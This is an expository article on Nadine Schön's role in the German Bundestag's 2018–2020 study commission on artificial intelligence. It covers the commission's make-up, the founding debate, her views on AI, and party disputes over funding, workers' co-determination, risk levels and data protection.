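# Nadine Schön and the Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

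## The commission and who spoke for the CDU/CSU

From 2018 to 2020, a study commission of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, examined artificial intelligence (AI) and made recommendations for lawmakers. Nadine Schön, a member of parliament for the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), spoke first for the CDU/CSU in the June 2018 plenary debate on setting up the commission and in the November 2020 debate on its final report. The CDU/CSU, or Union, is the joint parliamentary group (Fraktion) made up of the Bundestag members of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. Another CDU politician, Ronja Kemmer, was the Union's lead member on the commission.

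Schön, born in 1983, comes from Saarland in south-west Germany. She sat in the state parliament from 2004 to 2009, where she spoke for the CDU on research and higher education, and then in the Bundestag until 2025. She worked on digital policy well before the commission existed, and was on the Union's negotiating team for it in the coalition talks after the 2013 and 2017 federal elections.

### What a study commission is

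The Bundestag sets up a study commission (Enquete-Kommission) to examine a broad and difficult subject away from daily legislative business. Half of its members are parliamentarians, whom the parliamentary groups nominate in proportion to their size, and the other half are experts from research, business and society. According to a 2023 Bundestag guide to its committees, the experts have the same standing as the politicians, including a vote. The rules of procedure require the backing of only a quarter of the house, but in practice a broad majority supports every commission because its purpose is to find answers across party lines.

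Unlike study commissions, standing committees consist only of members of parliament. The Bundestag creates them at the start of each legislative term, usually one for each ministry. When the plenary, the full assembly, refers a bill to a committee, the committee debates it and recommends adopting it, rejecting it or adopting it with changes. The plenary then makes its final decision on the basis of this recommendation (Beschlussempfehlung). Committees can also choose subjects within their field to take up, mainly to check on the government.

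A study commission may not take part in legislative proceedings, either as the committee in charge or as an advisory one, and it cannot introduce a bill. *Tasks of study commissions*, an older Bundestag explanation in English, marks this difference by calling a commission's proposals plain "recommendations" (Empfehlungen). The Bundestag may rethink them before accepting them, or refer them to the standing committee responsible. They bind neither the Bundestag nor the government. The commission's only firm duty is to deliver a report, in principle before the legislative term ends. In a plain-language supplement of 2024, the Bundestag tells readers not to expect immediate effects from such a commission, whose findings may be used in laws years later or may only leave politicians and the public better informed.

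### The commission on artificial intelligence

The commission's full name was "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential". The Bundestag's English summary of the final report (2020) says the commission was established on 26 June 2018. That is probably the date of the motion, since the plenary debate took place on 28 June. The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with Bundestag president Wolfgang Schäuble attending, according to a press release issued that day by the Social Democratic (SPD) parliamentary group, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2018). Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired the commission, which ended its work with the final report of 28 October 2020.

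The commission had nineteen members of parliament and nineteen experts, near the upper end of the usual range of ten to forty people given in the Bundestag's supplement. Their task was to reach a common understanding of AI, study its present and future effects on different areas of society, and draft recommendations together. They deliberately did not define AI, a term some of them found awkward and emotionally charged, and described it instead. In practice they dealt mainly with learning systems, which derive how they work from data.

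Each parliamentary group chose its own experts, and the choices reflected the groups' politics. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018) lists four: the robotics researcher Sami Haddadin, Lothar Schröder from the national board of the trade union ver.di, Lena-Sophie Müller of the digital-society network D21, and the lawyer Jan Kuhlen. The Union's experts included Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the association of the German digital industry. The Union had seven of the nineteen experts, the SPD had four, and the far-right AfD, the liberal FDP, the Left Party and the Greens had two each.

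Most of the detailed work took place in six project groups, each responsible for one field. Two commission members, Schröder and the SPD member of parliament René Röspel, later compiled a reader for trade unionists from the final report. They counted 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups combined (Schröder and Röspel 2020). When the Covid-19 pandemic reached Germany, the project groups moved mostly to video conferences, and the commission had to drop a planned trip to Russia and Finland.

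### The six project groups

The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists the project groups' members as of 12 June 2020, including the chairs and the people who sat in each group for the CDU/CSU.

| Project group | Topics on the list | Chair | Union members of parliament | Union experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI and the economy | Industry and production, finance, services, innovation | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | Hansjörg Durz, Ronja Kemmer, Jan Metzler | Wolfgang Ecker, Tina Klüwer |
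| 2. AI and the state | Administration, security, infrastructure | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Left Party) | Christoph Bernstiel, Stefan Sauer | Alexander Filipović, Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, Sebastian Wieczorek |
| 3. AI and health | Nursing care, sport | Anna Christmann (Greens) | Claudia Schmidtke, Tino Sorge, Andreas Steier | Susanne Dehmel, Antonio Krüger |
| 4. AI and work, education, research | No further topics | René Röspel (SPD) | Marc Biadacz, Jana Schimke, Andreas Steier; deputy: Claudia Schmidtke | Susanne Dehmel, Antonio Krüger |
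| 5. AI and mobility | Energy, logistics, environment | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | Jan Metzler, Stefan Sauer, Felix Schreiner; deputy: Hans-Peter Friedrich | Wolfgang Ecker, Sebastian Wieczorek |
| 6. AI and the media | Social media, opinion-forming, democracy | Joana Cotar (AfD) | Hansjörg Durz, Ronja Kemmer | Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer, Jörg Müller-Lietzkow |

Each of the six parliamentary groups in the Bundestag chaired one project group, regardless of its size. Membership reflected the groups' sizes more closely. Not counting deputies, every project group had thirteen members: five from the Union, three from the SPD, two from the AfD and one from each of the other three groups. The Union had the most members in every project group, but never a majority. Together with the SPD, its coalition partner in government, it held eight of the thirteen seats.

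The Union's seven experts each sat in two project groups. They held three of the Union's five seats in the groups on the state and on the media, and two of the five in each of the other four. A project group text that the Union supported was therefore partly the work of these experts, who were not members of parliament and belonged to the Union's side by nomination. Their nomination alone does not justify attributing their views to Schön or hers to them.

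### Kemmer as the Union's lead member

Each parliamentary group names a lead member (Obmann or Obfrau) in every committee. According to the Bundestag's guide, this person keeps an overview of the detailed work, coordinates the group's course on the subject and represents its interests publicly. The lead member is also the main contact for the group's leadership on the committee's affairs. In sitting weeks, the lead members meet the committee's chair to agree the agenda, review upcoming dates, prepare decisions and settle organisational questions. The guide describes standing committees, but the study commission had the same office. Schröder and Röspel give Röspel's title as the SPD's Obmann in the commission.

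Ronja Kemmer held this post for the Union. According to her CV, she served from September 2018 to October 2020, the full period from the commission's first meeting to its final report. She also chaired the project group on the economy, as the list of June 2020 shows, and was a member of the one on the media.

The Bundestag's records of the commission's last weeks are consistent with the CV, which is the politician's own account. On 28 September 2020 the members presented their findings at a public event with a livestream. The Bundestag's programme, *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), set aside half an hour for the parliamentary groups to sum up and listed one member of parliament for each: Kemmer for the Union, Röspel for the SPD, Mario Brandenburg for the FDP, Petra Sitte for the Left Party, Peter Felser for the AfD and Anna Christmann for the Greens.

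A month later, the same six people, along with Kolbe and the experts Dehmel and Stefan Heumann, were present when Schäuble received the final report. The caption to the official photograph of 28 October, the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020), names them. Neither the programme nor the caption contains the words "lead member", and alone they show only that Kemmer appeared for the Union twice. But Röspel, the SPD's lead member, took the corresponding place for his group both times. Taken together with the CV, this means Kemmer was almost certainly the Union's lead member.

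### Schön's office and her place in the commission

Schön was part of the parliamentary group's leadership. She became one of the Union's deputy chairs in 2014, with responsibility for digital policy and for family affairs, senior citizens, women and youth. A deputy chair oversees a policy field for the whole group, across all the relevant committees and commissions, while a lead member manages the group's work in a single committee or commission and reports to the leadership. On questions of AI, Kemmer would therefore ordinarily have gone through the deputy chair for digital policy to reach the top of the Union.

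The SPD divided the work in the same way. Sören Bartol, as deputy chair of the parliamentary group, and Röspel, as spokesman for the SPD members in the commission, jointly issued its press release of 11 September 2018 on the choice of experts. Kemmer also held the two offices at different times, becoming a deputy chair of the Union only in April 2025, with a portfolio that included research, technology and digital affairs. Schön spoke first for the Union in both plenary debates, which a deputy chair with the digital portfolio could do without holding any post in the commission. A reader of those debates could therefore mistake her for the Union's lead member.

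Schön's absence from the June 2020 list, the September podium and the October photograph is only weak evidence that she did not also belong to the commission. The list covers the project groups on one date, so it would miss a commission member who had no seat in a project group, left earlier or joined later. The podium and the photograph included only one member of parliament from each parliamentary group.

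The dissenting opinions (Sondervoten) are better evidence. These are statements printed with the report in which members record their disagreement with the majority text. In its summary, the Bundestag notes two from the Union that concern the summary's own chapters, one on data and AI law and the other on society and the media markets. Eight members of parliament, including Nadine Schön, signed each one. Since dissenting opinions come from members of the commission, she almost certainly belonged to it when it finished its work.

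Schön was probably a deputy member, one who stands in for a full member. This is an inference from numbers and names, because the summary does not list anyone's status. If the Union had the same share of the parliamentary seats as of the expert seats, it had seven full members among the nineteen members of parliament, but eight signed. All of them except Schön also appear on the project-group list of June 2020. In the opinion on data, the first seven names run alphabetically from Biadacz to Steier, and Schön's comes after them, out of order, which would make sense if someone had added a deputy to a list of full members.

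## Schön's case for the commission in 2018

### The May resolution and the founding motion

The commission began as a project of the governing coalition. On 7 and 8 May 2018, the executive boards of the Union and SPD parliamentary groups adopted a joint resolution, *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (CSU-Landesgruppe, 2018). They committed to introducing a motion in June and seeking a vote before the summer break. Schön sat on the Union group's executive board as a deputy chair, but the resolution does not name its drafter.

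The boards wanted a balanced debate, and recommendations for promoting the potential of AI while limiting its risks. Their core questions were how to deal with AI, whether it needed national, European or international rules, and how far humans had to keep authority over decisions. Eleven more detailed sets of questions followed, in which the boards leaned towards opportunity. In the first set, they asked how to achieve a balanced debate that would put the opportunities in the foreground. In later sets, they asked how ethics might help create more value, and what economic conditions Germany and the EU needed to lead the world in AI. They also asked about collective agreements and co-determination at work, privacy, and areas of life where using AI would be ethically indefensible or ethically required.

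The planned title in May mentioned only social responsibility and economic potential. Volker Kauder, who chaired the Union's parliamentary group, still used that title on 26 June (Kauder 2018). By the vote two days later, the title also included "social and ecological" potential. The Greens probably influenced this change. In the plenary debate, the Green member Anna Christmann praised the cross-party talks that had produced such a comprehensive mandate, and her colleague Dieter Janecek thanked the coalition for taking up Green ideas (Deutscher Bundestag 2018).

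The Union, the SPD, the FDP and the Left Party tabled the motion, paper 19/2978. The Greens and the AfD also voted for it, so it passed with the support of every parliamentary group. Marc Jongen of the AfD complained that nobody had asked his party to co-sign. Schön called out that this was false, and Tankred Schipanski (CDU) then told Jongen from the lectern that all the groups had received the offer.

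### The speech of 28 June 2018

Sören Bartol of the SPD opened the debate with a question many people were asking: why set up a study commission when France already had an AI centre and the German government would present the outline of its own strategy in three weeks? He answered that a technology this disruptive called for a debate across the whole of society. Schön, who spoke third, after Uwe Kamann of the AfD, gave much the same answer but made a longer argument for it.

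Schön began her speech with examples of AI that people already knew. A robot called Sophia had greeted the guests at that year's Munich Security Conference and answered questions. Anyone who searched Google for "World Cup" saw a box of facts that Google compiled using deep learning, a form of AI that learns from large amounts of data. Germany had gone out of the World Cup the day before, and a Green member called the example a bad one. Schön then asked why people had begun to discuss AI so much more in the last few years if it was already part of everyday life. Her answer was that innovation was getting faster because there was more data, far more computing power and huge sums going into research.

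This had led some people to imagine the Terminator and machines seizing power over humans, while others hoped that AI would solve hunger and climate disasters, cure diseases and prevent epidemics. Schön took neither side. She said AI was the biggest driver of digitalisation, not just fashionable hype, and was already influencing medicine, transport, manufacturing, insurance and even the management of large companies.

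This rebuttal is incomplete, since a technology can be both important and overhyped. Schön's phrase about the biggest driver had already appeared almost word for word in the May resolution, and Bartol had used a version of it a few minutes earlier. Still, AI already affected many areas of life and was changing quickly, which was enough to justify a commission whether or not the more dramatic predictions came true.

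Schön said the main forces behind AI were large American companies and the People's Republic of China. China, she argued, was investing heavily in AI and putting it to use, but according to values that Germany did not want, with little or sometimes no regard for personal rights, data protection and the dignity of the individual. Germany therefore had to decide on its own rules and principles and relate them to other views of AI in the world. The Union wanted to shape technological change on the basis of "our social and cultural values", and Schön called "shape" (gestalten) the decisive word. She said Germany should develop its own solutions and bring them into the economy, rather than merely apply what others had made.

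This combines an ethical aim with an industrial one. A country that only buys AI systems can still regulate their use, but it has less influence over how they work. Schön did not state this link explicitly, and she proposed no measure in the speech that would have made Germany a producer.

The commission's task followed from this wish to shape AI. Members of parliament would discuss it with researchers, theologians, entrepreneurs, employers and trade unions, and Schön wanted the public to take part too. The commission would have to establish where Germany stood internationally and agree on ethical standards and principles for research and use, because humans must ultimately decide where and how far they want to use AI. Humans are also responsible for the data they feed into it.

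The principle of human decision covers the choice to use AI in a given field. Once people had agreed to that use, the principle would allow a machine to take individual decisions there. The SPD member Saskia Esken wanted a stricter rule, as she explained in an interview in *Das Parlament*, the Bundestag's weekly newspaper, in the same issue as its report on the debate, *Wenn Maschinen denken*. She wanted a human to have the final say in everything that affects an individual, or at least for the person affected to be able to demand it.

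### Martin Hebner's objection

Martin Hebner of the AfD had been heckling for some time. When Schön said the commission would have to work out how far AI was changing the world of work, he shouted that it had been doing so for ages. Schön called this a very intelligent interjection. She said that AI had of course long been changing work, and that politicians therefore had to help shape the change instead of watching from the spectators' bench.

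Schön then agreed to take a question from Hebner. Before entering the Bundestag, Hebner had worked on digitalisation at a large financial services company, where, he said, a project with IBM used AI to interpret customers' letters. He asked what was left to define when all this was already happening and the commission would not report until 2020, and whether Schön had any idea what was going on in business.

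Schön replied that Hebner misunderstood the task of politics. She said politicians should work with researchers and the businesses applying the technology to set the conditions under which the country could use technological opportunities and combat risks, not tell individual companies how to organise their work. Hebner shouted that she was far too late. The SPD member René Röspel asked whether Hebner had not listened to the previous speaker. Schön took up the point, saying that Kamann, from Hebner's own party, the AfD, had just called for the same thing in a thoroughly good speech, and that the party evidently still had something to discuss among themselves.

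The reply answers half of the objection well. Rules are still needed even though companies already use AI. A bank that uses AI to sort its letters cannot decide for everyone else what data such a system may use or who is liable for its mistakes. If anything, widespread use makes these questions more pressing. The jab about Kamann was also fair, because he had welcomed the commission and wanted it to lead to an immediate programme for developing AI on an ethical foundation.

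Schön had no answer, however, on the timing. A commission that reports after two years can come too late even if it studies the right subject, and Petra Sitte of the Left Party gave an example two speeches later. Sitte agreed with Schön that only a society-wide process could deal with the fundamental questions, but added that others needed quick answers. The EU was then reforming copyright law and would decide before the commission reported. The outcome would restrict text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material on which machine learning depends.

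Others in the Union had a better reply to Hebner. Two days earlier Kauder had told the group that the research minister, Anja Karliczek, and the economics minister, Peter Altmaier, would take concrete steps to promote AI while the commission deliberated. Schipanski made the same point in the debate, saying that the government would present its AI strategy that autumn and continue with the projects in the coalition agreement. He also argued that the commission came at the right time because AI was still in its early stages. On this view, the government would handle urgent matters while the commission worked on the slower questions. This answers Hebner if the government does act, which Christmann doubted. She had seen neither a concept nor a budget for the planned AI centre with France, and warned against using the commission as cover for delay.

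Mario Mieruch, a member without a parliamentary group, pointed out that five years after an earlier study commission on the internet and digital society ended, its experts still complained that hardly any of their proposals had led to political decisions, a problem that a punctual report would not solve.

### What the essay adds

Schön had only just turned to research ("We will talk about research") when Hebner questioned her, and soon after she answered, the chair told her to finish. She set out her views on research and many other subjects in a sixteen-page essay, *Künstliche Intelligenz: Die Macht erwacht?* (Schön 2018), whose subtitle translates roughly as "Is the force awakening?". It probably dates from around the time of the May resolution, because Schön refers to the decision to set up the commission and to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) taking effect on 25 May.

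Parts of the essay use the coalition's wording. A sentence about machines that can learn and increasingly transfer what they have learned to new situations also appears in the resolution, as does much of the description of the commission's purpose. Where Schön writes in the first person or goes beyond the resolution, the essay is better evidence of her own views than the speech is.

It opens with Sophia again, but Schön is more reserved about the technology than in her speech. AI had become a "hype topic", she writes, and AI with human-like abilities "is and remains" a thing of the future. This does not quite contradict the speech, in which she denied that fashion alone explained the interest in AI. Her main complaint is that Germans talk too much about the dangers. She writes that people's fears of losing their jobs or their independence deserve to be taken very seriously, but often keep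 them from seeing AI's enormous potential, from better traffic lights to the automatic detection of cancer in X-ray and MRI images. Schön suggests that one of the greatest effects may come in farming, where data from around the world could help farmers make the best use of every hectare.

On the risks, Schön holds that AI is a tool and that the evil comes from the people who use it. Her first example is Beauty.AI, a beauty contest judged by software. Most of the winners were white, and the developer admitted having given the software too few pictures of non-white people to learn from. This fits her argument badly, because it could happen without anyone misusing the software. Her other example, an app that puts the faces of uninvolved people into videos, fits much better. She was particularly worried about its use in cyberbullying.

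At the end of the essay, she returns to the problem that even developers cannot always trace how a system based on neural networks reaches a decision. As such systems make more decisions on their own, she expects growing pressure to justify those decisions or at least explain the results. She does not propose a legal duty to do so. On the day of the debate, Bartol (2018) went further in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen*, demanding democratic control of algorithmic decisions, a legal framework, and an oversight body or system to prevent abuse and discrimination.

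Schön is most specific about data. She sees no acute need to legislate on who owns machine-generated data, since companies settle access by contract. She says larger companies must not dictate terms to smaller ones, but does not explain how to prevent this, and the side with more bargaining power usually gets the better contract. She welcomes the GDPR as the first uniform framework for personal data in the whole of Europe, and is pleased that Germany secured a place in it for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and similar details by a code. Yet she considers the regulation outdated from the moment it applies, because it takes too little account of AI, blockchain and big data. She wants work on an evaluation to begin at once, without lowering the level of protection, but does not say which provisions should change.

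Schön mostly proposes measures to promote AI. Education comes first, from kindergarten to old age, so that people understand how digital systems work and don't become uncertain about them. She thinks Germany starts from a good position in research, with more than thirty years of federal funding and a national AI research centre, the DFKI, which she calls the largest AI institute in the world. She wants to strengthen the existing institutes, link them more closely and bring their results to market faster. She also wants more capital for growing start-ups, less bureaucracy for founders and easier hiring from outside the EU.

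Schön points to other countries to explain the urgency. China aims to lead the world market by 2030, and she describes factories there that fit workers with sensor caps to detect anger or depression. She expects Germans and other Europeans to reject such methods for the foreseeable future, and thinks AI that follows European ethics could become a competitive advantage. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, planned to spend about 1.5 billion euros on research, and Schön wants France and Germany to pool their strategies and build a joint centre. "We must act quickly," she writes of Europe. She was therefore closer to Hebner on speed than the exchange in the chamber suggests.

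### The dispute over public meetings

In both texts Schön called for a broad public debate. The Greens thought the commission's own rules hindered such a debate, and tabled an amendment, paper 19/3016, to open all its meetings to the public. Christmann told Schön that the Greens also considered a debate across society essential, but that if people were to be at the centre of AI, they had to be informed and involved, and the commission was wrong to meet behind closed doors. She said that newspapers were full of wild speculation about AI, that people would accept the technology only if they trusted it, and that even the German AI industry's association was asking for public information and debate. Jongen, speaking for the AfD, agreed that at least the ethical discussions should take place in public.

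The Left Party, the Greens, the AfD and one FDP member voted for the amendment. The Union and the SPD voted it down, according to Das Parlament. The protocol records the vote by parliamentary group and does not show how Schön voted.

No speaker from either coalition party gave a reason for keeping the meetings closed. Schipanski answered Christmann by name about the fig leaf but did not mention public access. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD, who later chaired the commission, came closest to giving a reason. She said she liked study commissions because their members debated intensively, relied on science and worked towards a consensus across party lines. People can change their minds or concede a point more easily without an audience, which is a common argument for confidential meetings. Kolbe did not make that argument, though a coalition that wanted to persuade the public could have been expected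 to.

The Greens' case also had a gap, because neither of the examples Janecek held up involved open committee meetings. In France, Macron and the mathematician Cédric Villani had discussed AI with citizens at more than 200 local events. Janecek also pointed to Finland, where he had enrolled in an online course on the basics of AI. These examples suggest that reaching people takes more than letting them watch, and Christmann in effect allowed for this when she asked the commission to make up for the missed chance with online participation or public forums.

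In practice, the commission opened some of its proceedings to the public. *Die 10. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2019), the agenda for 6 May 2019, lists a public opening talk on responsibility and transparency. *Die 11. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2019), the agenda for 3 June 2019, lists one public talk on justice and discrimination and four on data, which took up about 45 minutes of a meeting of two and three quarter hours. The members' questions and discussion, the project groups' reports and a vote on the definition of AI were closed to the public. A two-day retreat that November was entirely closed.

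The commission opened more of its meeting to the public on 10 February 2020, when it discussed bias, risk classes and the control of algorithms. According to *Die 18. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020), two of the planned two and a half hours were public, which probably included some of the discussion as well as the talks. Outsiders could therefore learn what experts told the commission, but saw much less of how its members argued and reached agreement.

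Online participation partly met Christmann's second request. In the closed part of their June 2019 meeting, the members decided to commission a study with public participation. Two organisations then worked on the concept. Liquid Democracy's *Enquete Commission AI* describes a platform on which people could answer the commission's questions and comment on each other's contributions. The comments were to go into an expert opinion for the commission, and from there into its recommendations. *Online participation and focus groups on the results of the Enquete Commission*, which the research institute nexus published in February 2020, well into the commission's second year, describes plans for focus groups to reach additional sections of the public.

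The platform was in use again at the public event on 28 September 2020, where livestream viewers could ask questions during the discussion, as the Bundestag's programme announced. By then, viewers could have had little influence on the final report, which the commission handed over a month later.

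## What the Union wanted and where the groups clashed

The commission's project groups worked in two rounds. The groups on the economy, the state and health went first, and the commission published summaries of their provisional findings in December 2019. The groups on work, mobility and the media followed, and their summaries came out in September 2020. The commission itself dealt with questions that cut across these fields, such as data, law and ethics, and its findings on them became the overarching part of the final report.

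By publishing results halfway through, the commission partly met the objection from 2018 that it would report too late. When the Bundestag debated these first results on 20 December 2019, Bitkom (2019) wanted the government to start acting on them the next day. The Greens later asked the government what it had done, arguing that a study commission has an effect only if the government takes up its recommendations. The Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* contains both their question and the government's answer.

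Each summary gave the position of the majority in its project group. Members who disagreed could publish a dissenting opinion only in the final report, though some put their objections in footnotes before then. Schröder and Röspel count 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them in a report of about 800 pages. Members were less divided on some subjects. According to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the talks on mobility led to joint recommendations, even though much of the debate was about ethics, law and data.

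### The Union's priorities

Andreas Steier's *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse* appeared on the day the commission presented its first results. Steier, a CDU member of parliament from Trier who sat on the commission, wanted opportunities and safety to go together. He said AI had to serve people and that data protection mattered, views almost anyone on the commission could have shared.

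Andreas Steier, by then the Union's rapporteur on AI, defended federal spending in *KI-Standorte in RLP*, written during an argument over AI sites in his home state, Rhineland-Palatinate. He cited the government's promise of three billion euros up to 2025, the 500 million the Bundestag had approved for 2019, and another 500 million in the draft budget for 2020.

The project group on the economy, which Ronja Kemmer chaired, thought three billion euros was rather little. In its summary, it acknowledged that Germany planned to spend more than France or Britain, but pointed out that a single Chinese city planned to spend 12.8 billion euros and that the Chinese company Alibaba had set aside up to 16 billion. The comparison is weak because the group gave no period for either sum and Alibaba's money is private.

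The majority in Kemmer's project group wanted the state to put more money into start-ups, applied research, computing infrastructure and the transfer of research to small and medium-sized firms. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes, where researchers could test AI under lighter rules in a particular place, such as a hospital or motorway. The project group wanted Europe to take its own path between the United States and China, but warned that leading on ethics would achieve little without technical skills, infrastructure and business models that can grow. Schön had similarly called in June 2018 for Germany to develop its own solutions.

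These proposals are probably close to what the Union wanted on the economy, but they are not a Union programme, because the Union held five of the thirteen seats and needed at least two more votes for a majority.

The Union and the SPD set out a shared position on European AI policy in the Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), their joint motion of 8 September 2020 on the European Commission's white paper on AI. They wanted an approach to AI based on European values, with improving people's lives as its guiding aim.

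Where the Union could not accept the final report, it wrote dissenting opinions, including the two that Schön signed.

### Funding AI as such, or only AI for the common good

A minority in Kemmer's project group wanted the state to fund only the development and use of AI that serves the common good, rather than AI in general.

The majority argued that German researchers were strong in basic research, but that companies were slow to turn ideas and pilot projects into large businesses and that Germany depended on others for computing power and cloud services. More public money, it argued, could give smaller firms more freedom to act and encourage them to invest more themselves. If this succeeded, the majority expected AI to strengthen the social market economy and social cohesion too. On this view, the state does not need to make the common good a condition of funding, because successful funding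 will lead to it.

The other side doubted that the benefits would spread by themselves. Some members of the project group pointed to the effects digitalisation was already having on social justice, the labour market and people's chances to take part in society, and feared that AI would make them worse. Petra Sitte of the Left Party later made a similar criticism of the commission's work as a whole. Hoffmann (2020) reports in *Nicht besonders clever*, published in the weekly *Jungle World*, that she objected to a focus purely on Germany's strength as a business location.

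Neither side could prove its case. The project group admitted that both sides could cite studies, and that nobody had reliable forecasts of productivity growth or a clear way to separate the effects of AI from those of digitalisation in general. It therefore recommended collecting better data on AI's economic effects before deciding on policy.

The underlying disagreement was over whether AI systems are neutral, an "empty shell" that people fill with good or bad purposes. If they are, the state can fund the technology broadly and regulate its uses afterwards. But if developers build their values into a system, the state helps choose those values when it decides whom to fund. Schön was close to the first view in her 2018 essay, where she called AI a tool. The commission favoured the second in its final report, writing in the ethics chapter that technology always has its developers' values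 inscribed in it.

The adopted text on funding has something for both sides. In the economy chapter passages that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the commission called for strategic support for applications that promise benefits to society "or" lasting potential for value creation, so an application could qualify on economic grounds alone. The next recommendation, which is closer to the minority's position, was to support specifically applications that promise added value for society, for instance by limiting new monopolies or serving social and ecological goals. In the overarching part, the commission asked for targeted public funding for applications that could help society but struggle to find a market.

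Schröder and Röspel chose their extracts for trade unionists, so the funding chapter as a whole may be less favourable to the minority than these extracts are. The December summary does not give the minority's names or parties. In the same document, the SPD and the Greens signed another objection as parliamentary groups, so this one may have come from individual members whose parties did not all agree with them.

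### Employees' say over AI

In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), René Röspel called work the SPD's central theme in the commission and said the party's job there was to protect employees' interests. The SPD wanted to do this through co-determination, transparency and training.

Co-determination gives employees a legal say in how their company is run. In most German firms they can elect a works council, whose consent the employer needs for certain decisions, including the use of technology that can monitor staff. Learning systems make this harder because they continue to change after the company introduces them, and may no longer work as they did when the council approved them.

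The project group on work, education and research, which Röspel chaired, wanted co-determination to cover the whole life of an AI system. In its summary for the Bundestag, the majority recommended that employees and their representatives help set a system's goals and configuration, and stay involved while the company runs, evaluates and develops it. They should have a say over the resulting amount and intensity of work, and a right to propose training and share in decisions about it. They should also be able to call on outside experts, with employers or the state paying.

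The majority wanted humans to keep making decisions about staff. It also wanted to bar personnel departments from using automated systems to process data that people cannot deliberately control. This ban would presumably cover the sensor caps in Chinese factories that Schön had described in 2018, though she had not proposed a law against them.

Two arguments supported legislating less. The occupational scientist Sascha Stowasser told the project group in January 2020 that the existing laws on health and safety at work were sufficient for AI, and that only the technical rules beneath them needed updating, for example to cover data glasses and smartwatches. The majority itself thought that lawmakers could not foresee every use of AI and should concentrate on the general framework. But Stowasser was talking about safety, and a safe system can still monitor employees too closely or make their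 work more intense. Co-determination is meant to address those problems.

The project group was also cautious about jobs. Earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed, but AI could affect mental work, most of which had not been automated before. In December 2019 Röspel had cited a government estimate that 1.8 million jobs would be lost and 2.3 million created in the coming years. His project group found little solid evidence for such predictions. Only 6 per cent of German companies were using AI in 2020, and another 22 per cent were testing it or planning to. The members ran out of time to examine the future of social security and suggested that another body do so.

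How the Union's five members voted on co-determination is not known. The SPD, the FDP, the Left Party and the Greens together had six of the thirteen seats, one short of a majority, so the recommendations needed support from the Union or the AfD. That support is much more likely to have come from the Union, since it governed with the SPD.

Schröder and Röspel's reader includes Schröder's own assessment of how far the final report met 21 demands by his trade union, ver.di. He found that it fully met fifteen, including early involvement of employees and support for works councils. It partly met four, including a separate data protection law for employees and a legal right to lifelong training. The commission did not adopt the demands for state-funded part-time work during training or for better protection of whistleblowers.

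Schröder helped write the report, and some of his marks look generous. For example, he gave full agreement to the demand for a compulsory check for dangers before any use of AI, but in the overarching part of the report the commission wanted to restrict requirements to high-risk applications.

### How to sort AI by risk

The summary on work marks only one disagreement, which was over risk levels. The Data Ethics Commission, a separate group of experts advising the government, had proposed sorting algorithmic systems into levels of "criticality", with stricter rules as the potential harm increases. The majority in the project group on work thought companies could use a similar scale when deciding on AI systems. A footnote records that the idea was controversial in the project group and in the Study Commission as a whole.

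The advantage of such a scale is that a harmless program for sorting spare parts faces fewer demands than one that selects job applicants. But the scale measures only harm, so a company that relies on it alone could reject a risky medical system that could save many lives. The project group therefore suggested that companies also examine how a system could benefit the different people affected by it.

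The final report uses criticality cautiously. According to the text that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the commission wanted to avoid placing all AI systems under general suspicion. It said transparency requirements should depend on how critical a system is in a particular use. It also wanted Germany to work towards a common EU strategy on risk that includes certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. It did not settle how many levels of criticality there should be or which applications would count as high-risk, which is what companies would most need to know.

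### Data protection

The split between the coalition partners was clearest on data protection. In its December 2019 summary for the Bundestag, the project group on the economy listed obstacles to collecting and processing personal data among the problems for AI in Germany and Europe. The SPD and the Greens said in a footnote that they did not consider data protection an obstacle.

The two parties had four of the thirteen seats. The summary's introductory note implies that the disputed sentence had a majority. If it did, at least three of the Union's five members must have supported it, because the AfD, the FDP and the Left Party together had only four votes. In that case, the Union must have opposed its coalition partner and relied on opposition votes.

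This dispute was partly about wording. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a rule can make data harder to collect and still be worth having. They disagreed about whether the burden on companies was a reason to change the rules. Even the majority wanted to wait for the European Commission's evaluation of the GDPR and for feedback from business and consumer associations before deciding whether reform was necessary. In the meantime, it suggested common criteria for the supervisory authorities and model documents for each industry to make the existing rules easier to follow. Schön, who considered the GDPR outdated, had also called for an evaluation in her 2018 essay.

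The final text of the overarching part is closer to the positions of the SPD and the Greens. Schröder and Röspel reprint a recommendation to preserve the balance the GDPR had achieved between data protection and innovation. The commission wanted to resolve remaining legal doubts about AI, partly through codes of conduct and certification. It also wanted lawmakers to consider making it a crime to deliberately identify people from anonymised data.

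Schön signed two dissenting opinions, one of which concerned data and AI law. Judging by her essay, she may have disliked the sentence about the GDPR's balance. But the commission's legal chapter also covers competition law and automated decisions by public authorities, and her signature alone does not show which part she objected to.

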